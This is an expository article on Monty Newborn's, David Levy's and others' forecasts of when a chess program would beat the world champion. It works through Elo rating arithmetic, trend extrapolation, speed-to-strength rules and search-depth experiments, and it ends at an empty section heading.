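# Monty Newborn's projections of when a computer would beat the world chess champion

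## Who Newborn was and how ratings can be turned into a forecast

Monty Newborn (born 1938) is a computer scientist, now an emeritus professor at McGill University in Montreal, who organised computer chess tournaments for more than two decades and wrote several books about them. During those years he estimated when a program would play as well as the human world champion, and such estimates also appeared in books he wrote with David Levy, a chess International Master. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, so the estimates can now be checked. They are a prediction from 1982, a rating chart in a 1991 book, and reasoning from computer speed around the time of Newborn's 1997 book on Deep Blue. Newborn and Levy wrote the 1991 book together, so the chart may be the work of either.

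### Newborn and the ACM tournaments

Newborn took a doctorate in electrical engineering in 1967, taught at Columbia University, and moved to McGill in 1975. He was both a competitor and an organiser in computer chess. At Columbia he hired an undergraduate, George Arnold, to write a chess program as a summer job. The program, Ostrich, entered its first tournament in 1972. Its best moment came in 1974 in Stockholm, at the first world championship for computers, when it reached a winning position against the Soviet program Kaissa in the last round but failed to find the win. Newborn recalled that the program was one level of search short. According to the analysis in Chess Programming Wiki's *Ostrich*, however, it missed two winning moves, one requiring a search of 19 plies (a ply is one move by one side) and the other 11. In 1982 Ostrich ran on eight linked computers, becoming the first chess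 program to compete on a parallel system.

The tournaments began in 1970, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society for computing, asked Newborn to arrange special events for its conference in New York. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006) that he put on a computer art contest, a computer music contest and a chess tournament, and that only the chess lasted. Ben Mittman of Northwestern University ran the next tournament in Chicago, and the two then organised the event together for years. It took place nearly every year until 1994, and there was also a world championship every third year. Newborn chaired the ACM's Computer Chess Committee from 1981 to 1997, according to McGill University's *Monty Newborn*, and in that role organised Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue in 1996. As head of the officials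 at the 1997 rematch, he oversaw the umpires, the appeals board and three expert commentators, according to Comeau's *On the scene with Deep Blue II* (1997), which also notes that he was never on Deep Blue's design team.

Newborn was unusually well placed to see how fast programs were improving, because the leading teams met under the same rules year after year, brought their newest hardware, and explained their methods at panel discussions. He came to call the whole series of competitions an experiment, which ended for him when Kasparov lost. He remembered progress as coming in jumps. One came with iterative deepening, in which a program searches one ply ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out. By his account, this took programs from the lower end of class A, the American category for strong club players, to almost master level in a year or two. Another came when Ken Thompson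 of Bell Laboratories built special-purpose chess hardware for his program Belle. Newborn said that at each stage some people declared that the machines would get no better.

A tournament among chess programs only ranks them against each other, so the whole field can improve without the crosstable changing. To show that one year's winner was weaker than a human master and a later winner was stronger, someone has to rate the programs on the same scale as human players.

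### Elo ratings

That scale is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who designed it for the United States Chess Federation (USCF). The world federation, FIDE, adopted it around 1970. A rating is a number for a player's strength, and a single rating means nothing by itself. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning: it predicts how the players will divide the points when they meet, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula now in use in the United States. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game is

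E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating difference *d* | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score per game | Expected points in six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 4.6 |

The two players' expected scores add up to 1, so a player rated 100 points lower should average 0.36 per game. The 400 in the formula sets the scale of the ratings. A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, and gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.91.

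An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it can be mistaken for the chance of winning. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), course notes, uses the term "points expectation" for this reason. A player with an expected score of 0.64 might win 64 games in a hundred and lose 36, or might win 50, draw 28 and lose 22. The formula doesn't distinguish between these results, which matters a good deal among top players because they draw often.

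After an event, a federation updates a player's rating by comparing the points the player scored with the points the formula predicted and adding a fixed multiple of the difference. If the multiple is 20, a player who scores 3 where the formula predicted 2.5 gains 10 rating points. Over many events, these adjustments move the rating towards the level at which predictions match results. Players rated about 2200 are commonly called masters, and those rated 2500 or above grandmasters. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800.

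Programs rarely played enough games against people for the slow adjustment to do its work, so writers on computer chess leaned on the performance rating. This is the rating at which a player's actual result in one event would have been the expected one. Suppose a program scores 4.5 out of 6 against opponents who all have ratings of 2300. That is 75 per cent, and solving the formula backwards, d = 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), gives a difference of 191 points and so a performance rating of 2491, close to grandmaster level. Now turn one of its wins into a loss. The score falls to 3.5, the difference to 58 points and the performance rating to 2358. One game out of six has moved the figure by more than 130 points. (A perfect score breaks the calculation altogether, because no finite rating predicts it.)

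Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* shows that there was little evidence for rating computers. Over some forty years, people and computers played notable games under standard tournament conditions numbering only in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The USCF treats a rating as provisional until it is based on more than 25 games.

There is also more than one Elo scale. The USCF and FIDE use the same kind of arithmetic on different pools of players, and nothing keeps the two sets of ratings aligned. Regan calls the drift between them proven. Under the conversion that Glickman and Doan give for FIDE ratings above 2000, in force since March 2024, the American equivalent is 20 + 1.02 × the FIDE rating, so a FIDE rating of 2800 corresponds to 2876. American programs earned many of their ratings in American events, while the figure usually given for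 a world champion is a FIDE rating. The gap may have been a different size in the 1980s, but if it ran in the same direction, anyone who put both ratings on one chart without converting them made the program look closer to the champion than it was.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast takes the ratings of the best programs in successive years, fits a straight line through them and extends it until it meets the champion's rating:

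date = current year + (champion's rating − program's rating) / (points gained per year).

A hypothetical program rated 2200 and gaining 50 points a year would catch a champion rated 2700 in ten years. At 40 points a year it would take twelve and a half years, and at 60 a little over eight. With the 50-point trend, an error of 100 points in the program's starting rating would shift the date by two years, and the six-game example above shows how easily such an error arises.

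The method assumes steady progress, but Newborn's own recollections suggest that progress was uneven. If, as he recalled, iterative deepening lifted programs from about 1800 to nearly 2200 in two years, a line through those two years alone would have put a 2700-rated machine about three years away, while a line through a flat period would have put it decades away. Using more years of ratings reduces the effect of any single jump on the slope, but the slope still reflects only how quickly past ideas and hardware arrived.

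The champion's rating can also change. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 and Kasparov's at 2851, and a program gaining 50 points a year would need more than a year to make up the difference. If the champion in the invented example gained 5 points a year, the program would close the gap at 45 points a year instead of 50, and the ten years would become eleven. Mixing the USCF and FIDE scales causes a similar error. Today's 76-point gap between them at the champion's level would make the forecast a year and a half too early.

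### Converting speed into strength

A forecaster can also use plans for faster hardware to predict stronger computer chess, if Newborn was right that brute calculation wins in the end. "A faster computer will eventually catch up with the smarter, slower computer," he said in the oral history.

The link between the two runs through search depth. A position typically offers about 30 moves, each with about 30 replies, and so on, which means that looking one ply further multiplies the work by 30. Programs escape most of this with alpha-beta search, a method of skipping lines that cannot change the final choice of move. Regan puts the best multiplier it can achieve alone at about 6. Whatever the multiplier is, it applies again at every ply, so equal *multiplications* of speed buy equal *additions* of depth. If each extra ply is also worth about the same number of rating points, then every doubling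 of search speed (the number of positions examined per second) adds a fixed number of points. This is the doubling rule. For a gain of *g* points per doubling,

new rating = old rating + g × log₂(new speed / old speed).

A machine eight times as fast has had three doublings in speed, so it gains 3*g* points. If speed doubles every *T* years, the program gains *g*/*T* points a year, and the forecast becomes the trend formula with a slope based on engineering instead of past results. This helps when someone is designing a machine much faster than any before it, because they can estimate its strength before it has played a game, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the value of *g*.

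Researchers could easily measure *g* by playing a program against a copy of itself with less time or less depth. According to Regan, Thompson did this with Belle and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra ply, but a later experiment with Joe Condon showed the gains shrinking beyond a depth of seven. Such gains may not carry over to human opponents. The deeper copy searches everything the shallower copy does and a little further, so it exploits exactly the mistakes the shallower one makes, whereas a grandmaster makes different mistakes. Ratings from games between computers can be placed on the human scale only if some of the same machines also play people.

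Specialists who knew all this still disagreed widely. In 1990 Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which had built the program Hitech, wrote that such projections had "time and again been found to overestimate the actual gain". They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. That same year the builders of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies, and more than 30 along critical lines. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers.

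### What "beating the champion" can mean

Both formulas give the date at which the program's rating equals the champion's. At that point each side is expected to score half the points, so the program is not yet favored to win. A forecast that a computer will "beat the world champion" could mean that it wins a single game, wins a match, or is the stronger player over many games, and these can happen years apart.

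Levy's 1978 match is an early case in which a forecast of a computer win would have been right about a game but wrong about the match. Levy had bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him within ten years, and he won the deciding match against Northwestern's Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. He also lost a game, the first that a computer had won against a master, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*.

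A program can have a good chance of winning a game against the champion while having little chance of winning a match. Suppose it is rated 100 points below the champion, 40 per cent of their games are drawn, and each game is independent of the others. Its expected score is 0.36 per game, which gives it a 16 per cent chance of winning each one. Over six games it has about a 65 per cent chance of winning at least one, but only about an 11 per cent chance of winning the match. The formulas forecast the date when the two ratings will be equal, and even then the program has only about a 40 per cent chance of winning the match, with a 20 per cent chance of a tie. So the first win in a game will probably come before the forecast date, while a match victory may come before or after it.

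Being better over many games is the sense of "beat" closest to what a rating measures, but it is also the hardest to test. Under the same assumption about draws, it takes about thirty games to tell a 100-point advantage from equality with reasonable confidence. Kasparov played twelve games against Deep Blue over two matches, and IBM rebuilt the machine between the matches.

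## The 1982 prediction and the 1991 rating chart

In 1977 Newborn made a forecast about strong players in general rather than the champion. At the second world championship for computers, where sixteen programs from eight countries competed in Toronto, he told a reporter that the best players had come to laugh seven years earlier and had now come to watch. "Seven years from now they'll come to learn," he added, as quoted in Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!*. The first ACM tournament had taken place seven years earlier, and according to the chess software publisher ChessBase, the blunders at the end of one drawn game there had the audience howling. The spectators in Toronto included Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who was working on his own program. The magazine still judged the best programs no match for masters.

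Taken literally, the remark meant 1984. A program could fulfill it without beating anyone, since a master can learn from a machine that is weaker overall but better at one part of the game. Masters first learned from computers in the endgame, where the machines could work out some positions completely. By 1989, computer databases had shown that accepted teaching about certain endings needed revision, and at least one grandmaster was using programs to prepare for tournaments. Newborn (2020) returned to the image in *The Laughing is Over*, which marked fifty years of ACM tournaments.

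### Five years, or never

Newborn made a much bolder forecast about the champion at an ACM tournament in the early 1980s, when he predicted that a program could become world champion within five years. Michael Valvo, the International Master who directed the event, said ten. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, said 15, and Ken Thompson, whose Belle won the tournament, said more than 20. Others thought it would never happen. The most common estimate was around the year 2000.

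These forecasts must date from the 1981 tournament, although later accounts place them at the 1982 one. Craig Stinson reported them in *Chess Championship: Machines Play, People Watch*, which appeared in the magazine *Softline* in January 1982, and that year's tournament did not begin until October. The 1981 tournament took place in Los Angeles from 8 to 11 November, with Valvo as tournament director, according to Chess Programming Wiki. Newborn's five years therefore ran out in late 1986.

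On 25 November 1981, mclure (1981), a user of the newsgroup net.chess, reported in *John McCarthy and computer chess* that Thompson expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years and thought that brute force, searching every line to a set depth, might have hit a "brick wall". In the same post, mclure called Belle and its rival Cray Blitz barely masters, and added that even this might be in doubt once human masters began to study their games. The user expected a computer champion in 25 to 40 years, from a program that combined deep search with a huge store of chess patterns.

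Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the forecasters were. Belle's USCF rating is usually given as 2250 in 1983. Anatoly Karpov, the champion in 1981, had a FIDE rating of about 2700, and Kasparov later passed 2800. The table uses 2250 as Belle's rating when the forecasts were made, which is generous, and does not adjust for the difference between the two scales.

| Forecast of November 1981 | Date | Points a year needed to reach 2700 | Points a year needed to reach 2800 |
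|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, 5 years | 1986 | 90 | 110 |
| Valvo, 10 years | 1991 | 45 | 55 |
| The Spracklens, 15 years | 1996 | 30 | 37 |
| Most common view | about 2000 | 25 | 31 |
| Thompson, more than 20 years | after 2001 | under 23 | under 28 |

Programs had been gaining about 45 points a year since the late 1960s, as the reconstruction below shows. Valvo's forecast roughly extended that trend, while Newborn's required at least double the rate. At the old rate, Belle would have gained about 230 points in five years, leaving it 220 to 320 short. Newborn's forecast makes sense as a bet on another jump like the one he remembered from iterative deepening, which was worth something like 400 points. Thompson, who had produced the most recent jump with Belle, did not expect another.

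### Levy's chart

In 1991 Levy and Newborn published *How Computers Play Chess*. The publisher promised expert insight into "just when computers will beat the world's best humans" in a summary reproduced in Albillo (1997), *How computers play chess*. Levy and Newborn addressed this question in the first chapter with a chart and a survey. Jay Whitley described both when he summarised the chapter in a discussion on the newsgroup rec.games.chess (Phelps and Whitley, 1993, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*).

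The chart showed the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985. In 1986, Levy had extended the trend and projected that programs would reach world-champion level in 1994. Levy's projection was already five years old when the book came out. It probably first appeared in his *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), a six-page article in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association, since the year and the question are the same.

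Newborn's joint byline on the book containing the 1994 projection is weak evidence that he held that view himself. *The Levy Bet*, a chapter in Levy and Newborn's previous book (1982), also carries both names, but Levy narrates the story of his wager in the first person. Newborn's own forecast, from 1981, had pointed to a date eight years earlier than 1994.

Levy thought chess programs improved steadily from year to year mainly because programmers shared ideas at the ACM tournaments. When Newborn interviewed him in 2005 for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled that programmers chatted during the games and went home knowing how their rivals did things. If he was right, the annual tournament helped to produce the straight line, and the line might be expected to continue as long as people kept meeting and had ideas to trade.

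### Reconstructing the trend

Two ratings are enough for a rough version of such a chart. What follows is a reconstruction and not Levy's own calculation. The starting point is Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and which played in human tournaments in 1967. Greenblatt believed that its official USCF rating was 1523, according to ChessBase. The end point is Belle at 2250 in 1983:

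(2250 − 1523) / (1983 − 1967) = 727 / 16 ≈ 45 points a year.

From 2250 there are 550 points to go to 2800, which at this rate takes about twelve years:

1983 + 550 / 45.4 ≈ 1995.

Northwestern's Chess 4.7 provides a point in between. Its 1978 rating is usually put at about 2030, close to the line's 2023 for that year, but a single point isn't enough to tell whether the gains came evenly or in bursts.

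The date of Belle's first master rating is slightly uncertain. The Computer History Museum's captioned photograph *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982) puts it in 1982. If that rating was 2200, the rate is still 45 points a year and the projected date is still 1995.

The rating assumed for the champion affects the projected date more. If it is 2700 instead of 2800, the line reaches it in 1993. Levy's date of 1994 corresponds to a target of about 2750. Kasparov's FIDE rating in the second half of 1986 was 2740, so a straight line through these ratings comes very close to Levy's answer. However, the programs' ratings are on the USCF scale. Today's conversion would turn Kasparov's 2740 into about 2815, which the line would not reach until the middle of 1995.

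The result depends most on the starting point, where the evidence is weakest. Mac Hack earned a rating of 1243 in its first tournament, while Greenblatt remembered a best tournament performance of 1820. Mac Hack did not enter the first ACM tournament, in 1970, and ChessBase puts programs at roughly 1400 that year, below Mac Hack's rating three years earlier. A line ending with Belle in 1983 could reasonably start from any of these numbers.

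| Starting point | Points a year | Reaches 2700 | Reaches 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack's first rating, 1243 | 63 | 1990 | 1992 |
| Programs in 1970, about 1400 | 65 | 1990 | 1991 |
| Mac Hack's official rating, 1523 | 45 | 1993 | 1995 |
| Mac Hack's best performance, 1820 | 27 | 2000 | 2003 |

Changing only the line's starting point moves the projected date by up to ten years for a target of 2700 and twelve for 2800. The last row is particularly relevant because Whitley described the points on Levy's chart as performance ratings. A chart that used Mac Hack's best event and an ordinary result for Belle would be much too flat. Using best events throughout would remove some of the distortion, but not reliably, because luck raises each best result by a different amount.

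By 1989, before the book was printed, results since 1985 had given more reason to trust the trend. In December 1988, Hsu reported in *Deep Thought claiming Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1988) that Deep Thought, which he had built with fellow students at Carnegie Mellon, had a performance rating of about 2660 on the USCF scale over 25 games. The reconstructed line is at about 2480 in 1988 and does not reach 2660 until 1992. Deep Thought's official USCF rating that year was lower, at 2551, but still about 75 points above the line.

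People other than Newborn later drew similar charts. The one most often reproduced comes from a 2002 article by Coles in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. That article is also the source of a common estimate that over forty years the best machines gained about 40 rating points a year and the best humans about 2. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reprints the chart and notes that it seems to mark the present as about 1993, so everything to the right of that would be projection. The Computer History Museum's *Timeline of sample computer chess systems and their equivalent ratings over time* (2005) shows estimated ratings for several leading programs beside the levels of human players.

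### The survey at Edmonton

In 1989, 24 teams from nine countries competed in the world computer chess championship in Edmonton, and Deep Thought won all five of its games, according to Chess Programming Wiki. Levy and Newborn's book also printed estimates by 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended of the year in which a program would "be able to defeat the human World Champion".

Whitley gave the mean of the finite answers as 2005, and thought the median was about 2000. At least one person, David Cahlander, who had worked with Chess 4.7 at Control Data, answered "never". That answer can't be averaged, and leaving it out makes the group look more optimistic than it was. The median can include it, because a median depends only on the order of the answers. A mean five years later than the median also suggests that some people gave very late dates. Among about forty people, one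 answer of 2100 would raise the mean by more than two years.

The other answers Whitley listed were 1994 from Feng-hsiung Hsu, 1995 from chess master Larry Kaufman, 2000 from Cray Blitz author Robert Hyatt, and 2014 from Levy. Whitley did not quote Newborn.

Readers of the newsgroup asked whether "defeat" meant winning a game or a match, and one of them guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another thought a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one after losing a game to a machine that kept improving. Hyatt, who had taken part in the survey, replied that he had understood it to mean a match for the title, if such a thing were possible. He thought that several programs could already be expected to win at least one game out of twenty against Kasparov, whom he rated 200 to 300 points above the best of them. A gap of that size implies an expected score of only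 three to five points out of twenty for the program, counting draws.

Others besides Hsu expected the champion to lose to a computer soon. In March 1989, *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) reported Hans Berliner's prediction that machines would outplay the champion within four years, though Berliner's own group was far more cautious in its 1990 paper. In February 1990, the magazine Compute! (1990) quoted Jim Adams of the ACM, who also predicted it would take four years, even though Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought the previous October.

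Kasparov had erred in the other direction. When asked at a press conference in Paris in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

### Why Levy doubted his own line

Levy's personal guess was 20 years later than the date on his chart. He may have wanted a program to be clearly stronger than the champion, not just equally rated, before he would say it could defeat the champion, which might explain some of the gap. But at the old rate, gaining an extra 100 points would take only about two years.

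He also had reason to think that ratings overstated the machines' strength. Keene quoted Donald Michie, the British artificial intelligence researcher, on the programs' weakness against "computer-hostile modes of play", which Michie credited Levy with pioneering. A champion who prepared specially for a computer might do better than expected from the two ratings. This can't explain the gap either, because 20 years at 45 points a year is about 900 points, and nobody thought the ratings were wrong by that much.

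So Levy must have expected progress to slow dramatically. Deep Thought had an official rating of 2551 in 1988, and reaching 2800 in 2014 would have required gaining fewer than ten points a year. His chart showed what would happen if the past rate continued, but by 1989 he evidently didn't believe it would.

Levy's experience may have encouraged that view. When the American computer scientist John McCarthy told him in 1968 that a program would beat him within ten years, Levy thought it was "utter nonsense". He offered a bet of £500 when he was earning £895 a year. Michie took half of it immediately, others joined later, and by about 1974 the total had reached £1,250. In the Computer History Museum interview, Levy said that McCarthy hadn't realised how much there was in chess. Levy won the bet, so for ten years he had been right to discount the confidence of some of the best-known people in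 artificial intelligence.

In December 1989, months after Edmonton and shortly after he answered the survey, Levy lost all four games he played against Deep Thought in London (Thompson 1990, *ComputerChess History*). The book still printed his answer of 2014.

### Hyatt and the passed pawn

Hyatt gave the fullest argument for expecting a slowdown. In March 1993, in the discussion that Phelps and Whitley had started, he changed his survey answer from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020, because he had been puzzled for a couple of years by how a program should value an isolated passed pawn.

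A passed pawn has no enemy pawn in front of it on its own file or the neighbouring ones, so only pieces can stop it from reaching the far side of the board and becoming a queen. It is isolated if no friendly pawn stands on a neighbouring file to protect it. An isolated passed pawn sometimes wins the game, but sometimes it ties down the pieces defending it and is captured anyway. To tell which will happen, a player has to judge how long each side needs to bring its pieces to the right squares. Hyatt could usually judge this himself, but his program could not search far enough ahead to reach the outcome after the pawn was created and all the pieces were rearranged, so it had to rely on a general rule about what passed pawns are worth.

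He had seen the rule fail two weeks earlier, in the last round of an ACM tournament. His program had a solid position with Black and created an isolated passed pawn on the c-file. It rated its position highly, but became so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. The same decision had led to wins in similar games. Another program had a large bonus for placing a rook on the seventh rank, where rooks often attack pawns. It kept its rook there even though there were no pawns to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere.

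This was an argument against extending the line at all. Hyatt accepted that general rules and fast search would carry programs past masters and perhaps past International Masters. That had largely happened by 1991. Kopec, Newborn and Valvo wrote in *The 22d Annual ACM International Computer Chess Championship* that all but two of the twelve teams at that year's tournament were clearly playing at master level. But Hyatt thought programs were winning on tactics, often from positions full of weaknesses, because human opponents overreached while trying to exploit those weaknesses. Kasparov did not fall for such tactics. If Hyatt was right, the points gained between 1967 and 1985 came from punishing a mistake that the champion rarely made, and they were a poor guide to how quickly programs would gain the last few hundred.

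He acknowledged that his case depended on the champion surviving the computer's tactics. He doubted that Deep Blue would reach its planned depth of 14 plies, but conceded that its tactics would be nearly overwhelming if it did. Search and knowledge are also less separate than his example suggests. A program that searches eight plies ahead needs a rule to judge whether a pawn will fall on the twelfth, while one that searches 14 plies can find the loss directly. The fate of some pawns would still be settled more than 14 plies ahead. Whether there were enough of these to save Kasparov depended on how much strength each extra ply would add.

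## Estimating strength from search speed, up to the 1997 book

A forecast based on search speed, measured in positions examined per second, requires estimates of how much deeper a faster machine will search and how many rating points the extra depth is worth. After the 1997 match, Levy (1997) compared this method with extrapolating from yearly gains.

### From speed to depth

Even with alpha-beta search, a program has to be about five times as fast to look one ply further, according to *a short history of computer chess*. Around 1980, supercomputers examined about 5,000 positions a second and could search seven plies. Thompson's Belle examined 180,000, or 36 times as many, which should have added a little over two plies, and it searched eight or nine in total.

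The same arithmetic roughly fits later machines. Deep Thought II, which won the 1991 ACM tournament, examined 5 million positions a second. Kopec and colleagues calculated that this came to 900 million positions in a three-minute move. It usually searched every line to ten plies and tactical lines further. It was 28 times as fast as Belle and searched about two plies deeper. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue: The Re-match* that IBM gave the speed of the 1997 Deep Blue as roughly 200 million positions a second. Being 40 times as fast as Deep Thought II should add another two plies, for a depth of about 12, although Newborn spoke of 14 at the time.

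A program that searches deeper wins games because it sees trouble while it can still avoid it. In the deciding game of the 1991 tournament, M Chess, running on a personal computer, had a slightly worse endgame against Deep Thought II. It could probably have held on by advancing a pawn to make room for its king, but it captured a pawn instead and lost. In his notes, Valvo blamed the mistake on the program's inability to look deeply enough. Newborn lost a few informal games to Deep Blue and compared the experience to playing an octopus with eight tentacles, all waiting to take a piece.

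Deep search could also make up for a lack of chess knowledge. At the 1980 world championship for computers in Linz, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that depth more than compensates for missing knowledge, though it was only one playoff between two programs.

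### How many points a doubling is worth

Newborn was one of the first people to put a number on the value of speed. In 1978 he compared how many positions various programs searched in three minutes with their strength in tournaments, as Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, recounts. His rule, as Condon and Thompson reported it in 1983, was that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. They assumed that each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, which is about two and a half doublings:

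log₂ 5.5 ≈ 2.46, and 2.46 × 100 ≈ 246 points per ply.

Newborn compared different programs, though, and the faster ones may also have been better written. Playing a program against a shallower copy of itself removes that problem. Heinz collected the results of several such experiments, all at depths between three and nine plies. The last column of the table converts them to points per doubling, using Condon and Thompson's figure of 5.5.

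| Program | Year | Games per match | Points per ply | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 20 | 246 | 100 |
| Belle | 1983 | 20 | 217 | 88 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 16 | 195 | 79 |
| Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 1990 | 16 | 232 | 94 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 20 | 228 | 93 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 80 | 200 | 81 |

The averages agree well, but the individual matches were far too short to show whether the gains shrink with depth. In Thompson's first experiment, Belle at four plies scored 16 out of 20 against itself at three, which implies a gain of 241 rating points. At five plies it scored 14.5 out of 20 against itself at four, which implies a gain of 168. Scoring one and a half points less over 20 games therefore reduced the implied gain by almost a third. Heinz estimated that at least 1,000 games per match were needed.

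Wikipedia credits Levy and Newborn's 1991 book with an estimate of 50 to 70 points for each extra ply, but the book almost certainly meant each doubling of speed. A ply takes two and a half doublings, so the estimate as Wikipedia gives it would make a doubling worth only 20 to 28 points, which is hard to square with this table. If the estimate is per doubling, a ply is worth roughly 120 to 170 points, which is less than in the self-play experiments but not wildly so. At least one later tester of chess programs also remembered the figure as points per doubling, though without being certain of the source. Newborn's own figure in 1997 was 60 points per doubling, the middle of that range.

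A doubling of speed and an extra ply are easy to confuse as units because the relationship between them has changed. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked on a forum whether Thompson's 100 points per doubling still held, and Hyatt replied that an extra ply was now worth only about 50. Modern programs skip so many moves that searching one ply deeper often takes less than twice the time, whereas a brute-force machine of the 1980s took five times as long.

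### The 1985 hypothesis

Newborn tried a way of measuring the value of depth without playing any games in his 1985 article *A Hypothesis Concerning the Strength of Chess Programs*. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded how often its preferred move changed as the search went deeper. He assumed that a new choice at greater depth was generally a better one. If so, the rate of changes should indicate how much strength each ply adds. Later researchers usually state the hypothesis as a proportion:

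gain from the next ply = gain from the last ply × (share of moves changed by the next ply / share changed by the last ply).

If one ply changes the chosen move in 32 per cent of positions and adds 200 rating points, and the next ply changes it in 28 per cent, the hypothesis predicts that the next ply will add 175 points. If the rate of changes levels off, the gain per ply does too, and strength rises linearly with depth.

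According to Heinz, Newborn's data closely matched Thompson's results from Belle's games against itself. Newborn's data also went two plies deeper, into the range relevant to beating the champion. Belle had a rating of about 2250 at eight plies, so at 200 points a ply it would have needed about 11 plies to reach 2800. If each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.5, searching 11 plies required about 30 million positions a second, six times the speed Deep Thought II reached in 1991. Thompson recalled in a 2005 interview that his own rough calculations had put world-class play at 12 or 13 plies.

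In 1997 Newborn and Hyatt repeated the experiment at greater depth in *Crafty Goes Deep*. Hyatt's program Crafty searched 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply to the fourteenth, each extra ply changed the chosen move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz (1999) got similar results with his own program, DarkThought, and found that 30 to 50 per cent of the new choices were moves the program had not chosen at any earlier depth. The rest were moves it had chosen before, as happens when a program alternates between two moves of nearly equal value. Heinz's *Experimental Results* also corrected the Crafty data by removing four duplicate positions and recounting the changes, because the published numbers did not match the original results file. The rate of change was still steady after these corrections.

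Under Newborn's hypothesis, every ply up to the fourteenth should have been worth about as much as the ninth. Heinz's later experiment with the commercial program Fritz 6 suggests otherwise. He played 14,650 games between versions that differed by one ply, enough to measure the gains reliably.

| Depths compared | Games | Deeper version won | Drawn | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plies against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 159 |
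| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 84 |

Heinz concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the gains were smaller at the greater depths, and Haworth recalculated the figures and found even stronger evidence for this. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often but did not lose more often. The gain fell by more than a quarter between nine and twelve plies, depths over which Crafty and DarkThought had kept changing their moves at a nearly constant rate. Fritz is a different program, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis outright. But the most likely explanation is that many of the later changes replaced a good move with one that was only slightly better.

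### Berliner's objection

Heinz's results came too late to help anyone forecast Deep Blue's strength. The warning available at the time came from Berliner's group, which wrote in 1990 that projections from search speed had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. In the group's own experiment, Hitech, which had more chess knowledge, gained fewer points per ply than the cut-down Lotech. This suggests one reason for the overestimates, since a forecaster who measured the value of depth with a crude program would expect too much from a sophisticated one.

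The experiment also showed how much a program's chess knowledge could be worth, which a forecast based only on speed leaves out. In the crosstable Hyatt posted to the newsgroup thread *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999), Lotech at nine plies scored 8.5 out of 16 against Hitech at seven. Hitech's knowledge was therefore worth about two plies. Without it, a machine would have to be 30 times as fast to make up the difference.

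Deep Blue's 1996 match with Kasparov makes it possible to check the objection against games with a human. Newborn put the machine's rating at 2700 on the strength of that match, and it ran at half the speed of the 1997 version, or about 100 million positions a second. That was 9.1 doublings from Belle. Newborn's early rule of 100 points per doubling would have predicted

2250 + 9.1 × 100 ≈ 3160.

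Even on the American scale, 2700 is only 2774. The actual gain was about 57 points per doubling, and some of that came from better programming. So Berliner's group was right about the old rule, at least if six games give a fair idea of Deep Blue's strength. The 50 to 70 points in Levy and Newborn's book look about right.

The earliest doublings seem to have added more rating points. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, traced computer chess from a rating of 800 in 1956 to more than 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings at roughly 80 points each, which again includes gains from better programs.

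### The 1997 book

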